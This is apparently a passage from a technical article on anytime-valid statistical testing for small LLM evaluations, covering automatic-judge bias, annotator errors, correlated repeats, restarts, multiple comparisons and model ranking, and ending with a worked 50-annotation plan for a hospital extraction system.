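Arawjo studies smaller evaluations, with fewer than 100 cases, and uses fixed-sample tests. He mainly warns against running a test on the judge's raw scores, even if the judge agrees closely with people. In his simulations with numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest at "almost perfect" agreement for many agreement measures. The risk also remained for pass/fail verdicts and Cohen's kappa.

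An automatic judge that agrees closely with human annotators can still mislead if its errors all favour one side. Suppose two prompts both fail 10% of the time, but prompt B's outputs sound more confident, so the judge misses a fifth of B's failures and makes no other errors. The judge is right on 99% of all outputs and gives failure rates of 10% for A and 8% for B. If it scores 5,000 outputs from each prompt, an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for a difference that doesn't exist. Scoring more outputs would tend to lower the p-value further without correcting the bias.

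Arawjo applies the prediction-powered correction to nine common tests, including some that compare ranks. His software, evalstats, estimates the weight given to the automatic scores cautiously, because a weight calculated from a few annotations is unreliable. One example compares three models on 80 items each, with 25 human annotations for the correction.

His simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ², his measure of its alignment with people, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. If ρ² is the squared correlation, as in the first table, then 50 annotations combined with the judge's scores give about as much information as 83 annotations alone when ρ² is 0.4, and about as much as 62 when it is 0.2.

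These thresholds are hard to check with small samples. If the estimated ρ² from 25 annotations is 0.4, the standard approximation for a correlation gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.68, which is consistent with either a useless judge or a very good one. With 50 annotations, the interval is still about 0.18 to 0.60.

The software's minimum of 15 cases also applies to the human labels behind a correction. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely based on his simulations and on earlier work in which the correction performed poorly with very few labels. Fifteen labels can still be too few to reveal a judge's errors. A judge that disagrees with the expert on 5% of cases shows no disagreement in 15 annotations 46% of the time, and 15 agreements in a row rule out only disagreement rates above 18%. An evaluator who sees no disagreement in 15 annotations should therefore base any claim about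 the system's failure rate on the annotated cases alone.

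## What the statistical guarantee does not cover

An e-process limits false conclusions to 5% only if, when the null hypothesis is true, it stays true for every case. Whatever has happened so far, the chance that the next case counts as a failure must be one that the null hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is "the failure rate is 5% or more", that chance must always be at least 5%, so that a bet on clean cases can't make money on average.

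The condition doesn't require independent cases. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compares models on a fixed set of questions that arrive in random order without repeats, so each result changes the odds for the next one. Every bet is adjusted to the questions that remain. If five of 50 cases fail and the first 20 are clean, the next one fails with probability 5/30, and the evaluator can bet against that rate instead of 5/50. This is why 22 clean cases were enough in the earlier example to show that fewer than five in a pool of 50 fail.

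An evaluator can't tell from the results whether the condition held, because 59 clean verdicts look the same either way. The condition depends on how the cases and verdicts were produced, and ordinary evaluation practice violates it in several ways.

### When the annotator is wrong

The test sees verdicts, so the rate it examines is the rate of marked failures:

marked rate = p × (share of failures the annotator catches) + (1 − p) × (share of good outputs wrongly marked).

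If a system's true failure rate is 1%, and an annotator catches every failure but also marks 3% of the good outputs as failures, the marked failure rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or 3.97%. Showing that a rate is below a 5% limit takes about 121 cases on average when the rate is 1%, but about 2,500 when it is 3.97%, because the growth rate of the evidence falls from 0.0247 per case to 0.0012. The 2,500 figure assumes a bet on the marked rate. The bet on 1% from the earlier sections would lose evidence in most runs.

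These false alarms only waste annotations, but missed failures can cause false claims of safety. If a tired annotator misses half of the failures, as Yan warns can happen, a system that fails exactly 5% of the time is marked as failing only 2.5% of the time, and the probability of 59 clean verdicts in a row rises from 4.8% to 22%. If the annotator misses one failure in five, the probability is 9%.

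Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of how common such errors are. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of the outputs as failures and have a Cohen's kappa of 0.3, the top of the range that Yan often sees. They agree on 93% of all outputs, but when one marks an output as a failure, the other does so only a third of the time.

Automatic judges disagree too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) had two LLM judges label the same responses to harmful requests as refusals, partial answers or full answers. They agreed on 89.1% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.62. At least one judge was wrong on each of the other 10.9%, so the less accurate judge was wrong on at least 5.4% of all responses. If that judge were used to test a 5% limit, its error rate would be larger than the limit.

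A second expert can remove most false alarms by checking only the marked failures. In the example above, that means about five extra verdicts in 121 cases. The evaluator has to set this rule beforehand, and any real failures that the second expert clears add to the misses.

If the annotator can miss failures, the evaluator needs a different null hypothesis. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the annotator catches at least 80% of failures. A true failure rate of 5% or more then implies a marked rate of 4% or more, and testing the 4% limit takes 74 clean cases instead of 59. If the annotator may miss half of the failures, the limit is 2.5% and the test takes 119 clean cases. An evaluator who doesn't know the miss rate can still make a valid claim about the failures that this annotator would mark, and should word it that way.

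### Ten prompts sampled five times

Evaluators with few inputs often run each one several times. Ten prompts with five attempts each give 50 verdicts, but if a prompt is hard for the system, it is hard at every attempt. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two attempts at the same prompt. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 verdicts are worth about 17 cases. With ρ = 0.2 they are worth 28, and with ρ = 1 they are worth ten.

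The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to clean runs. Suppose that failure rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, with an overall rate of 5% and ρ of 0.5. All 50 verdicts are then clean 31% of the time, compared with 8% for 50 independent cases. An evaluator who takes 60 clean verdicts on 12 prompts as proof of a rate below 5% would be wrong about such a system 25% of the time.

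How strongly attempts resemble each other depends on the system. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful requests through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). Across these 20 settings, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, the label changed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of calculation differences on the hardware and partly because of the judge. At temperature 1.0, it changed for 13% to 24%.

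Larsen concludes that a single attempt per request is unreliable. For one of the models, a single attempt matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. But repeating attempts adds little to an estimate of the overall rate, since all 20 labels were the same for 72% to 82% of the requests. The changes were also concentrated in certain kinds of request. In a closer look at one model, labels were unstable for 89% of requests for copyrighted text and for none of the requests about self-harm. These are small models, and larger ones may be more or less stable.

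For a claim about new inputs, the best use of 50 annotations is therefore 50 different prompts with one attempt each, at the settings that users will have. If the repeats already exist, the evaluator can place one bet per prompt instead of one per attempt. Let y be the share of a prompt's attempts that failed. Against a 5% limit, the multiplier

(1 − y) / 0.95

averages at most 1 if prompts fail 5% of the time or more on average, however similar the attempts are. A prompt with one failure in five multiplies the evidence by 0.84. Ten clean prompts bring the evidence to 1.7, compared with 13 for 50 clean cases on different prompts.

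Repeats are more useful when the claim is only about a fixed set of prompts, but the order then matters. If nine of ten prompts never fail and one always does, the average failure rate is 10%. An evaluator who attempts each prompt five times before moving to the next may get 45 clean verdicts before reaching the bad one. A bet on clean cases against a 10% limit brings the e-process above 20 at the 29th verdict, which supports the false claim that the average failure rate is below 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but the null hypothesis assumes at least a 10% chance of failure at every attempt, and the chance at each of these was zero. Choosing the prompt for each attempt at random fixes this.

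Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, found two real models that had nearly the same average score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although each was clearly better on some questions. In their simulations, a method that bet question by question declared one model better too often when the models' strengths differed like this, or when several scores came from the same conversation.

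Gao and colleagues' method, BB-EDGE, runs every model on the whole benchmark several times and updates the evidence after each complete run. It divides the benchmark into blocks that don't affect each other, such as separate conversations, and sets the stake on each block in proportion to its size. They prove that with any other split, some pattern of the models' strengths and weaknesses across blocks would make the evidence tend to grow even though neither model is better. The evaluator has to choose the blocks before seeing which choice gives more conclusions. They also warn that different random seeds don't guarantee independence, because runs may share a cache or a state on the provider's server. If there is any doubt, the whole run should count as one block.

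### Edits, restarts and the wrong population

Suppose a team has 40 clean cases in a test of a 5% limit, revises the prompt, and continues the same test. The evidence stands at 7.8, and 19 more clean cases will bring it past 20. If the new prompt fails exactly 5% of the time, this will happen with probability 38%. The first 40 verdicts apply only to the old prompt, so the new version needs a new e-process starting at 1.

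Evidence from earlier versions has some use if the team changes the null hypothesis to "every version so far has had a failure rate of 5% or more". The whole sequence is then valid. A rejection shows that at least one version had a failure rate below 5%, which is rarely what a team wants to know before a release.

If a team edits its prompt to fix the failures it found, the new version will do better on those cases than on others, so testing it requires new cases as well as a new e-process. A change in the rubric also requires new cases. If an expert decides at case 30 that a wrong date format shouldn't count as a failure, regrading the first 30 cases applies a rule that the expert chose after seeing the results. The old cases can still help the evaluator choose the next bet. Providers also update hosted models without any action by the evaluator, so it is worth recording the model version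 with every output.

Restarts are harder to notice because each attempt looks correct by itself. Suppose an evaluator bets everything on clean cases, sees a failure at case 8, discards the sample as unlucky and draws a new one. An evaluator who keeps doing this will eventually get 59 clean cases in a row from a system that fails exactly 5% of the time, after about 390 cases on average. With three independent attempts, each valid at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false claim can reach 14%.

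Reporting every attempt fixes this, because e-values from separate attempts can be combined. If the first attempt ended at 0.3 and the second at 25, the product is 7.5 and the average is 12.7, and neither is enough. The evaluator has to choose between the product and the average beforehand, since picking the larger one afterwards is another form of selection. The evaluator can also plan for a restart by splitting the starting money equally between two attempts. To succeed alone, an attempt then has to reach about 40, which takes 72 clean cases instead of 59.

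None of these repairs helps if the cases come from the wrong population, just as an evaluator can't estimate the overall failure rate from 50 cases of patient contacts. If every note came from one ward, the evaluator can either draw cases from the other wards too or narrow the null hypothesis to that ward, which makes the claim valid but less useful.

### Several claims at once

A team that tests ten prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false claim, will often make at least one false claim. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making any false claim in a set, and an evaluator who wants to act on whichever claims succeed should limit that rate to 5%.

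Multiplying the e-values of successive batches, as in earlier sections, requires each one to be an e-value given everything that came before, so it fails when the same data are used twice. If two nearly identical rubrics grade the same 50 outputs and each gives an e-value of 5, the product of 25 counts the outputs twice. Averaging, which earlier sections used for parallel bets, is valid however the e-values are related, because the average of quantities with means of at most 1 also has a mean of at most 1.

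The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the threshold of 20 by the number of claims. The number of cases needed grows more slowly than the threshold, because each clean case multiplies the evidence. To show a failure rate below 10%, the minimum rises from 29 clean cases for one system to 39 each for three systems and 50 each for nine.

Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, study a better method that uses averages. Suppose that three prompts have e-values of 50, 30 and 4 against the hypothesis that their failure rates are too high. The average is 28, which is above the threshold of 20, so the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that all three rates are too high, but that doesn't identify a good prompt. To accept a particular prompt, the evaluator needs an average of at least 20 in every group of hypotheses that includes it.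 The first prompt passes because its lowest average is 27, with the third. The second fails because its average with the third is 17. Under Bonferroni, with a threshold of 60, no prompt would pass.

A shortcut called *e-Holm* sets the threshold at 20 plus the sum of the amounts by which e-values below 20 fall short of it. In the example, the threshold is 20 + 16 = 36. A weak third prompt therefore makes claims about the other two harder to establish, which is a drawback of testing prompts that have little chance of success.

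The e-values in an average must all be taken at the same time. If one e-process is at 38 while the other is at 1, and later the positions are reversed, the average is 19.5 both times. Averaging the two peaks would give 38, but the peak of an e-process isn't an e-value. Hartog and Lei concede that when the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available, the best e-values can be so much weaker than the p-values that combining them more effectively doesn't make up for the difference.

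### Ranking more than two systems

Ranking ten models involves 90 hypotheses, because there are 45 pairs and either model in a pair could be the better one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SERPANT, which ranks models from people's choices between two answers. It runs an e-process for each direction of each pair and chooses the next comparison by a kind of tournament, to focus people's time on the models that are hardest to separate. According to Khosravi and Huo, it applies the Bonferroni correction to all the ordered pairs. For ten models, each e-process then has to reach 1,800, which takes about two and a half times as many comparisons as reaching 20, the threshold for a single hypothesis.

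Khosravi and Huo reduce this burden for models that answer the same questions. Their method starts with every ranking of the models and discards those that the data contradict. The evidence against a ranking is the average of the e-processes for all the claims that would be false under that ranking. For example, if the ranking puts A above B, the average includes the e-process for "B is better than A". The method reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common.

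One simulation compared six equally good models on 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times. Standard rank intervals, which are valid for a single look, were wrong at some point in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. The new method was wrong in 1.6%. On real results for the 20 best of 395 models, it had confirmed half of the true differences after half of the questions on the exam benchmark MMLU, but none at the same point on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

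BB-EDGE, the method of Gao and colleagues, separated 41 of 45 pairs among ten models after two complete runs of GSM8K, or about 26,000 answers. The next best method with the same guarantee took six runs, or 79,140 answers. In 9 of 20 single runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20, although only three closely matched models changed places.

Robot trials are closer in cost to expert annotation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AnyRank* that researchers usually compare robot control programs after 20 to 30 trials each. AnyRank divides the permitted error among all pairs of programs, and when it decides a pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the undecided pairs. It also prioritises new trials of the programs that could settle a comparison soonest. An evaluator can guess the ranking in advance, for instance from a simulator, and a bad guess increases the number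 of trials needed but doesn't make the conclusions less reliable. The totals below are from simulations with a permitted error of 10%.

| Programs | Most trials per program | Trials with AnyRank | Trials with Bonferroni | Pairs decided by AnyRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1,102 | 1,170 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 500 | 2,480 | 2,855 | 44 of 45 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 3,259 | 5,191 | 45 of 45 |

The saving in trials over Bonferroni is small for five programs and large for ten when the cap is high. In either case, each program needs more than 200 trials. On RoboArena, a public benchmark with real robots, 5,106 evaluations of seven programs weren't enough to separate the best five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. The benchmark's ranking method, which has no error guarantee, ranked all seven, but the ranking changed between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations.

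Fifty annotations are too few to rank systems unless the systems perform very differently. The annotations are better used to test one claim about one system, or to compare two systems that the evaluator expects to differ widely.

### A plan for 50 annotations

The hospital from the earlier sections has money for 50 annotations and wants to know whether its extraction system fails on more than 10% of cases. Before the first verdict, the evaluator writes down the following:

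1. The cases are 50 different notes, drawn at random from all wards, with one of the 28 categories drawn at random for each. Several categories from one note would not be separate cases, because a confusing note can spoil all of them.
2. A failure is whatever the clinician marks as one under the current rubric. The model, the prompt and the rubric stay the same until the end.
3. A failure rate of 10% or less is acceptable. The evaluator tests two null hypotheses, "the rate is above 10%" and "the rate is 10% or less". Only one of them can be true, so both tests keep the threshold of 20.
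4. Against "the rate is above 10%", the bet follows the best plan for exactly 50 cases, which allows one failure. A system at the limit passes that plan with probability 3.4%. The evidence is the current probability of passing, calculated at a 10% failure rate, divided by 3.4%.
5. Against "the rate is 10% or less", the bet is on a 30% failure rate, as in the earlier 30-case example.
6. The evaluator stops when either e-process reaches 20, and after 50 cases at the latest.

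Nobody has to do these calculations during the evaluation. The first e-process reaches 20 after 39 clean cases in a row, or after 47 cases with one failure. The second reaches it with, for example, four failures in the first nine cases, six in the first 20 or 12 in all 50. The exact binomial probabilities of each outcome are:

| True failure rate | Evaluator concludes "10% or less" | Evaluator concludes "above 10%" | No conclusion |
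|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 2% | 76% | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.2% | 68% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 92% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 46% | 53% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

The plan works for systems that are very good or very bad, but for a system with a 5% failure rate, half the 10% limit, it reaches no decision two times out of three. If the clinician misses one failure in five, the chance of approving a system at the limit rises from 4.7% to 11%, so the report should state that the claim covers only failures the clinician would mark.

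The evaluator has to decide in advance what happens if neither e-process reaches 20, since this is the most likely outcome over much of the range. Otherwise, the team will tend to read the result as whichever answer it hoped for. One reasonable rule is that the hospital keeps having a clinician check every extraction, as it would if the system had failed, and records that the failure rate is undecided. It also records the number of cases and failures, both bets and both e-values.

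The second failure reduces the first e-process to zero, which makes approval impossible under this plan. The evaluator can stop there to save money, or continue if it would be useful to show that the system is over the limit. A second attempt at approval with new cases would raise the total chance of a false approval to as much as 9.5%.

If the hospital expects to pay for more annotations later, it should replace the first bet with one on a 2% failure rate. This makes approval within 50 cases less likely, as the earlier comparison with the fixed plan showed. But if one of the 50 cases fails, six more cases without a failure next month would be enough to establish the claim.
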